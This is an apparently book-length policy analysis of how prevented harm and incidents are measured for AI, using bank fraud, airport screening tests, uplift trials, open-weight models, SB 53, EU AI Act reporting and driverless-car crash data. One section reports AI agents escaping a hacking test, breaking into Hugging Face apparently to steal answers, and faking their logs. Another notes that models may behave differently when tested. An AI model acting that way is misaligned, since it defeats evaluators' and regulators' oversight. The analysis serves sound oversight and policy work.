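A company that wants credit for its safeguards will usually publish the number of attempts it blocked. That number depends on how many people try as well as on how good the safeguard is:

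| | Attempts | Share blocked | Blocked | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguard | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Weaker safeguard, more attempts | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 | 800 |
| Good safeguard that also deters | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |

Counting blocked attempts can rank a weak safeguard above a strong one and the safest situation last, because deterrence leaves fewer attempts to block. If deterrence cuts attempts from 1,000 to 200 and the company blocks the same share of them, its count falls by 80%. A regulator who rewarded high counts would conclude that the company's safeguards were failing.

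The share blocked is a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing how many attempts the company missed. A company could estimate that number with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose an automatic filter flags 600 accounts and human investigators, working separately, flag 500, with 300 accounts on both lists. The investigators found half of the accounts the filter flagged. If they also found half of all the abusive accounts, there are 1,000 in total, of which 800 are on at least one list and 200 are on neither. This estimate is probably too low, because the same careful criminals are likely to escape both methods.

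The other way is to plant attempts and see how many the safeguard catches. Airports have done this for decades.

### Banks, money laundering and airport screening

Banks probably come closest to measuring prevented harm. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, puts the unauthorised fraud that banks stopped in 2025 at £1.68 billion, or 70% of the amount criminals attempted to steal this way. A bank knows the amount of each payment it declines, and a payment with a stolen card normally succeeds if the bank approves it, so p, the probability that the fraud would otherwise have succeeded, is close to 1. Banks also learn about most of the fraud they fail to stop, because customers report missing money.

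They don't know r. A thief whose stolen card stops working can try another card or another kind of fraud. The 70p covers only payments the account holder did not authorise. In the same year, losses from scams in which victims made the payment themselves rose 19%, or about £92 million, to £576.4 million, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Unauthorised losses fell by 5%, or about £37 million. Better card security may have pushed criminals towards deceiving customers directly, in which case banks displaced some of the £1.68 billion rather than preventing it. But scams may also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper and more convincing fake messages, and the totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

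Criminals also seem to adjust the size of their thefts. Unauthorised cases rose 11% while the total amount stolen fell, so the average theft shrank by about 14%. The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to get past the banks' defences. UK Finance counts a case only when someone loses money, so its case numbers exclude failed attempts.

Estimates are less reliable when there was no attempted payment to measure. A police unit that the banks fund reported saving £273 million in 2025, up from £64.9 million the year before. Its detectives may have become four times as effective, or they may have caught gangs that would have stolen more. The figure depends on a guess about how much the gangs would have gone on to steal. UK Finance also has a reason to publicise high figures, since it uses them to argue that technology and telecoms companies should do more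 and pay more to stop scams.

Reports of possible money laundering are further from the harm. Banks must tell the authorities about suspicious transactions, and financial firms in the United States filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained why more reports can mean less information. If a government fines banks for missing a suspicious transaction but not for reporting an innocent one, banks report almost everything, and investigators struggle to find the cases that matter. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed a group of them in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. Investigators sometimes use a report years later, so 4% probably understates how useful the reports are. The Government Accountability Office (GAO),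 which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that banks received little feedback on whether their reports were useful. Without that feedback, neither the banks nor the public can tell how much crime the 4.6 million reports prevented.

Undercover testers try to carry mock weapons past airport screeners. In 2015 American journalists obtained the results of one round, in which testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The screening seemed close to useless, yet terrorists had not hijacked an American airliner since 2001. Locked cockpit doors and intelligence work may have protected passengers, or few people may have tried. Potential attackers may also have been deterred because they thought the screeners were better than they were, in which case publishing the results would have weakened that deterrent.

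The same agency reports that its screeners found 6,737 guns in 2023, most of them loaded. Travellers usually say they forgot the gun was in the bag. In these blocked attempts, p, the chance of a hijacking, was almost zero.

Auditors at the GAO have criticised the tests too. In 2016 they reported that screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated tests that airports' own staff had been running. In 2019 they found that the agency had formally resolved none of the nine security weaknesses that testers had recorded in its tracking system. A regulator could copy the tests by sending harmful requests to a chatbot through ordinary accounts, and the GAO's 2016 finding is a good reason not to leave this to the company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might refuse a tester and help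 a criminal, much as a screener might search more carefully after a tip-off.

Even a perfect test would measure only the share of attempts blocked. The regulator would still need to know how many people try, how many would succeed and what else they could use.

### What AI companies' threat reports show

AI companies publish case studies of people they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and also used an automated chatbot to talk to their targets.

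These reports are good evidence that people misuse AI models in particular ways, and other companies can use the details to find the same groups, but they don't show how much harm the bans prevented. A company can report only the abuse it knows about, and it may learn of that abuse from someone else. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating the group after a lead from WhatsApp. Without that lead, it might have had no case to report, and the public record would have shown less misuse.

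The reports contain some evidence about r, and it suggests that many banned users have alternatives. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly banning people who seemed to use several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. The February 2026 update reports that a Chinese influence operator also used several models, and adds that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. If a scammer loses one of five tools and carries on with the other four, the ban prevents much less than the scam's total takings.

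Companies could make r easier to estimate by reporting how many banned groups came back and how long each took. But they would see only the groups that returned to the same product, so they could not tell a group that gave up from one that moved to a model running on its own computers.

### Uplift trials

Researchers can estimate both the chance that misuse succeeds and the value of other routes in a single trial, by giving some people an AI model and others only the alternatives. Such trials measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that officials and companies increasingly cite these trials in decisions about releasing models.

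If people succeed with probability p₁ using the model and p₀ without it, then

p × r = p₁ − p₀

because blocking the model removes only the extra successes. Dividing by p₁ gives r = (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is p₁/p₀. This is the formula for the probability of causation, and here too it counts only net effects.

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners in biology, and they got very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Participants worked for eight weeks on harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a virus. The staff who judged the results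 didn't know who had used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the formula, r is therefore about 30%, but could be anywhere from zero to 62%.

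Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on written and computer-based problems and found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which would put r at about 76%. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI.

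| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Setting | Physical laboratory, 8 weeks | Questions and coding problems, up to 13 hours each |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47; the other 10 alternated between AI and no AI |
| Safeguards | Safety filters off | Normal safeguards on |
| Effect of AI on success | About 1.4 times (0.74–2.62) | 4.16 times (2.63–6.87) |

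Both results can be right, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Participants in the laboratory trial said that YouTube helped them more than any single AI model, and those with AI grew less impressed by it between the second week and the eighth. The models often gave them wrong information on one of the harder tasks. In the computer-based study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices could have got more out of the models. People have had more practice with AI since then, and the models are better, so a trial with the same design might find a larger effect today.

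Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If the true rates were 6.6% and 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that an uplift study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions of dollars, while a written test of a model's knowledge costs tens to hundreds of thousands.

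Time limits these trials as much as money does. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and the results came out six months after it ended. One of the trial's researchers wrote, in reflections published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that such studies often don't fit companies' release schedules. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and described shared libraries of tasks as one emerging remedy. Reusing the same tasks would at least let researchers compare one year's models with the next year's.

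Neither study estimates the chance that a real attack would succeed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, which makes success easier than in real life. But participants had only eight weeks, and a determined person might spend years. A trial with volunteers can't measure how many people want to cause mass harm, how hard they would work or what damage they would do, so even a very large one would leave B and D unknown.

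The studies help a regulator decide which safeguards are worth having. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. They were answering scientific questions, and a company might reasonably let its model help with many of these, so the figure doesn't show that the safeguards would fail against an obvious request for help making a weapon.

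### Marginal risk and open models

Whether misusers have other routes to the same harm matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run and change them. A company can't ban a user from a model that runs on the user's own computer, and it can't recall the files. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that governments should judge such releases by their marginal risk, meaning how much the release would raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies.

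The argument has force, because if a criminal can already download a model that does the job, preventing the release of a second one protects nobody and deprives researchers and small firms of a useful tool. OpenAI applied this reasoning when it prepared its own open model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave extra weight to "differential harm" because it would have few ways to intervene after release. OpenAI compared its model with rivals already available, including three Chinese open-weight models.

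The choice of baseline can decide the result. TechInformed reports official tests in which models attempted a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the best earlier open-weight model reached step 11 and leading closed American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore added six steps compared with earlier open models but nothing compared with the closed ones. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary criminal can't easily do, so the criminal's alternative was probably somewhere between the two baselines.

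Small increases in danger can also add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that is no more than 10% more dangerous than the best model already available, and each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last. After 15 releases, the available models are about twice as dangerous as at the start, even though every release met the rule. Companies could justify their releases by pointing to each other's. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any of these models existed, would prevent this, but it would also lead the regulator to block models that add no danger beyond what is already available.

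A comparison with existing tools made on a model's release day may not hold for long. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that other people can later retrain an open model in ways that weaken its safety protections, and it proposes new evaluations when certain changes occur. It also finds that most current evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open models will pose relative to closed ones.

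Some developers have tried to measure marginal risk in trials with people. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of a model called Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. The difference was not statistically significant, one participant's result was an outlier, and the trial covered a single virus. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A small trial can easily miss a large difference, and comparing two models does not show whether either helps more than a search engine. If regulators accept "no significant difference" as proof of safety, companies may come to prefer small trials, because they are more likely to produce that result. A regulator could instead require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below a limit, so that a company with little evidence would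 fail.

### Hacking ability removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. Its engineers had found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws with more training, even though nobody had tried to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the engineers removed security-related material at two stages of training but kept general coding tasks.

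Moonshot then measured the effect. It gave each version recently disclosed flaws in real software, with the usual protections switched on, and up to three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
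| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Maier calls this a rare comparison of a model with and without a safeguard. He also notes that the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, and that outsiders can't check the result because the test is Moonshot's own.

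Moonshot's stated goal was relative to other models. It did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By its own figures, it met that goal even among open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4.7 points behind DeepSeek's model, but would have been 4.8 points ahead without the cuts to its hacking ability.

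Moonshot measured how much capability its model lost, but nobody has measured how much harm this prevented. The safeguard works by making the model less capable, so there are no blocked requests to count. People also run the model on their own machines, where the company can't see what they ask for. The test shows roughly how much p fell for one kind of task. However, a hacker who fails with Kimi can turn to DeepSeek's model, which suggests that r is small. Someone could also retrain Kimi on the missing material.

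The cuts might even have done some harm. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find and fix weaknesses in their own software, including old programs that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at showing a defender which flaws are dangerous. If defenders use the model more than criminals do, the cuts could leave software less secure. The 9.5-point fall on the benchmark would be the same whether security improved or worsened.

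### California's exclusion for available information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, contains a counterfactual test. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Only a few kinds of incident count, including one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

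The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. If a library book or an ordinary website contains much the same instructions, the model's answer doesn't count towards catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exclusion among the amendments to the bill, along with the removal of a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

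Other AI models don't count as an alternative source. A company can't escape the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, though the usual marginal-risk argument would allow this. California's baseline therefore stays fixed as models improve, which avoids the problem of many small increases in risk adding up. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, excluded information that an ordinary person could find from sources other than the very large models it covered, so a smaller AI model would have counted as an alternative.

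The baseline can change because people publish what AI models tell them. If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the information becomes available from a website. The Act doesn't specify whether the forum post counts as a separate source.

The exclusion also applies only to information. A textbook can describe a procedure, but a model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Whether that advice is "substantially similar" to the textbook is a hard legal question. A narrow reading of the exclusion would keep personalised help covered by the law, while a broad one would exclude much of what worries biologists, since most of the underlying science is published.

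Uplift trials suit this question well. The control group in the laboratory trial could use the internet but no AI, which is almost exactly the comparison that California's wording implies. Any extra success in the AI group came from something that participants couldn't easily get elsewhere. A company could run such a trial to find out whether its model falls under the exclusion, but the Act doesn't require one. The developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, publishes a summary of the results, and can conclude from a few web searches that the information was already available.

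## Counting incidents, crashes and complaints

SB 53 also requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. Reported incidents are the most direct proxy for harm because they have already happened, whereas test scores only indicate what might happen. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. How much evidence it generates depends on how the law defines an incident and how many incidents people notice.

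### What AI companies must report

California's law, which covers only developers of the most powerful models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined in the previous section, turns into actual harm.
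- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description, and say whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model. O'Melveny, a law firm, says the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation.

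New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template with closely matching definitions, but the later laws set shorter deadlines. New York allows 72 hours (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

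The EU's AI Act has two reporting systems, one for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
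| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for irreversible damage to critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

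A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and gave them two start dates. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The AI Office, rather than national authorities, will receive reports about some systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models.

The public has seen almost none of this information. California's emergency office must send its first summary of incidents to the legislature on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Nobody can obtain the underlying reports through a public records request, and even the versions legislators see may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters 2025). Illinois will publish an anonymised summary from 2028 (Hoodline, *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot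 Seat*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

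Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out two of the four categories. The deception category requires no injury, but it excludes some tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion as covering the evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is open to argument. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not tampering with records, but the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported later in August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Someone would still have to show that the tampering revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

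Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models that the law did not cover. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

European law did better. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The rules for general-purpose models set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a report can be due even if no one has been injured. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic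 how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Which harms could meet the definitions

The American laws cover deaths, injuries or losses of more than $1 billion. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have a lower threshold and cover more kinds of harm, including serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Of the three harms examined here, lost skill and prevented misuse meet neither definition, and damage to public reasoning could meet the European one only in unusual cases.

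Suppose doctors' loss of skill causes 240 extra cancers among a million patients over ten years, as in the earlier example. That is nearly five times the Californian threshold, but the cancers would not qualify because they are spread over hundreds of hospitals and are not a single incident.

The AI Act counts harm that a system causes indirectly. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider must report a serious harm if it would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the AI's error. In one example, an AI wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

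Lost skill weakens that causal link. If a doctor would have found the condition 70% of the time without the AI, the AI's error probably caused the miss. If reliance on the software has cut that rate to 45%, the doctor would probably have missed the condition anyway, and the same error no longer passes the test. When the software is switched off and a deskilled doctor misses a growth, there is no AI error to report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also limits reports on AI medical devices to violations of fundamental rights, because separate rules cover injuries from devices. Those rules focus on device faults too.

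Damage to public reasoning comes closer to being reportable. The draft guidance lists the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests that a "widespread infringement" can harm. The event must also be a serious incident involving a high-risk system. That category would include a system built to influence how people vote, but normally not a general chatbot. The guidance also limits reportable rights violations to those that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". A credit-scoring system that rejects everyone with names from a certain region qualifies, but one unfair refusal probably does not. The Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still listed the guidance as a draft after the start dates moved, so this restriction could change.

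Incident counts leave out prevented misuse. A blocked request causes no death, loss or rights violation, so no company has to report it as an incident.

### What crash reports revealed about driverless cars

Regulators have counted incidents involving self-driving cars for more than a decade. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes that happened while an automated system was in use or within 30 seconds of its use. The order covered both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need a human to watch the road. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes.

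The first figures, published in June 2022, showed 273 driver-assistance crashes for Tesla and 90 for Honda over about ten months. Tesla had roughly 830,000 equipped cars on American roads and Honda about 6 million, so Tesla reported about 22 times as many crashes per equipped car. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while Honda had to rely largely on customer complaints. Tesla owners may also have driven many more miles with their systems on. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare manufacturers.

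The reports were more useful for finding specific faults. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 cars in May 2025 after at least 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. None of the collisions had injured anyone, so a regulator who counted only injuries would have missed the pattern.

Incident reports can also be misleading. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, after officials learned about the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000.

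NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 to reduce the burden on companies. Companies got five days to report serious crashes, and they no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. For minor crashes of driverless cars, the agency set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage. This removes trivial scrapes from the data, but it might also remove some collisions with gates.

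### Why California's disengagement count misled people

California also required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the system fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Newspapers ranked companies by the average distance their cars drove between disengagements. Apple reported roughly one disengagement per mile in 2018, when it recorded almost every takeover. For 2019, the Chinese technology company Baidu reported one every 18,050 miles and Waymo one every 13,219.

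Baidu's lead was based on six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few events, its long-run average could have been from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles between disengagements. Companies also chose their own roads and decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary, so a cautious driver in central San Francisco would produce a worse figure than a relaxed one in a quiet suburb.

Disengagement counts also stopped covering the cars that mattered most, because a car with no driver inside has nobody to take over, and the reporting requirement applied to test vehicles, not commercial services. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific data, including system failures, hard braking and vehicles stuck in traffic.

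### The missing denominator

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on three quantities:

reports = λ × E × ρ

A regulator wants to know the rate of harm per mile or per conversation, but the number of reports also depends on the number of miles or conversations and the share of harmful events that someone reports. If reports about a chatbot double from 40 to 80 a year while its use triples, the rate of harm has fallen by a third, provided the share reported stays the same. None of the four items in a Californian incident report measures use, so the state cannot calculate a rate from the reports alone.

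Even when the regulator knows the distance driven, rare events provide little information. If deaths occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a company must drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5%, so

n = −ln(0.05)/λ.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, according to a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They estimated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

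By September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, in both of which another vehicle ran into the Waymo. With only two, the true rate of fatal crashes could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so deaths alone could not show whether the cars were much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Serious injuries are more common, which makes a comparison easier. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference too large to be chance.

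That comparison needs a fair human baseline as well. Driverless cars' sensors record almost every contact, but NHTSA estimates that 60% of human crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone are never reported to the police. Comparing every reported driverless crash, however minor, with the human crashes in police files would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Serious crashes allow a fairer comparison because people report nearly all of them.

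Regulators have no agreed measure of chatbot use comparable to miles driven for cars. A company could report incidents per user, per conversation or per hour, and its ranking against competitors might change with the unit. Nobody has measured a human baseline for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

### Counting less visible harms

A few governments have tried to count harms that leave no physical damage. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually from July 2027 how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data.

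The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, so the largest companies will probably report the most referrals whatever the quality of their products. Companies of equal size can also report the same number for different reasons:

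| | Users | Users in crisis | Share detected | Referrals | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10 million | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot B | 10 million | 30,000 | 30% | 9,000 | 21,000 |

Chatbot B might attract lonelier people or leave its users worse off, and the law does not require the company to find out which. A referral also does not show that the user called the crisis line. Descriptions of how each company detects suicidal thoughts may therefore be more informative than the number of referrals.

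New York law requires larger employers to give notice before mass layoffs, and in March 2025 the state's Department of Labor added a question to the form about whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. An employer that answers yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. Bloomberg News reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes.

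AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 cuts in 2025. A company may like to tell investors that AI makes it more efficient but see only trouble in telling a labour department the same. An honest employer may also be unsure, because the question is counterfactual. A bank that dismisses 300 people after a bad year and uses AI to cover some of their work may not know whether it would have kept them without AI. The form also misses companies that stop hiring, and a decline in hiring may be how AI first affects many younger workers.

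Medical devices have a much older reporting system. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and many malfunctions, usually within 30 days. In a 2024 study, Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports on devices that used AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell.

Information about errors is predictably missing when the errors are hard to notice. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but when software overlooks a tumour, people who rely on the software will think the scan is normal. If another scan reveals the cancer two years later, the hospital may have no reason to check which version of the software read the first scan.

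### Under-reporting

Reporting systems miss most events even when the law requires reports. In 1986 the GAO estimated that the FDA received reports of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that reporting systems typically missed 94% of side effects from medicines.

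If incident reporting systems for AI worked as well as the typical system for medicines, regulators would receive reports of 6 in every 100 incidents. A campaign that raised this to 12 in 100 would double the number of reports even if safety did not change. A regulator could correct for this if the share reported were stable and known, but that share differs among hospitals and companies and tends to jump when a problem is in the news.

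With AI, there are further reasons why harms go unreported. The companies hold most of the evidence, and a user who got bad advice may never learn that it was bad. In California, the state cannot easily tell a company with no incidents from one that does not look for them. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Members of the public can submit reports through the state's portal (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*), but very few people outside the companies could have seen agents tampering with their own logs.

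### Near misses in aviation

Aviation regulators partly make up for the small number of accidents by collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

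The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which is not their regulator and removes names before sharing them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Even this many reports do not give a rate, because reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns users of the database not to infer from it how common a problem is. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found, in data the FAA already had before the collision, that aircraft and helicopters there had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in a little over three years.

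AI regulators could also collect reports of near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53's deception category already works somewhat like a near-miss rule because it requires no injury. But California has no equivalent of the FAA's penalty waiver. After OpenAI published details of the break-in, the attorney general opened an investigation, and companies will consider that when deciding whether to report their next near miss. Waiving penalties also has a drawback, since some of the events companies disclose will deserve punishment. The FAA limits this problem by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from its waiver.

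Recording near misses would help least with gradual harms. A hospital can record each time a doctor misses a growth while the software is down and a colleague later finds it, which would be a useful warning of lost skill. But nobody can list the near misses in a gradual decline in how well a country's people reason.

### When incident counts work

Counts measure harm well when someone notices nearly every event and the regulator knows how much people used the product. Airbag deployments in driverless cars meet both conditions, and card fraud comes close. The car records each deployment, companies know their mileage, deployments are common enough to produce a result within a few years, and researchers can estimate how often human drivers' airbags deploy.

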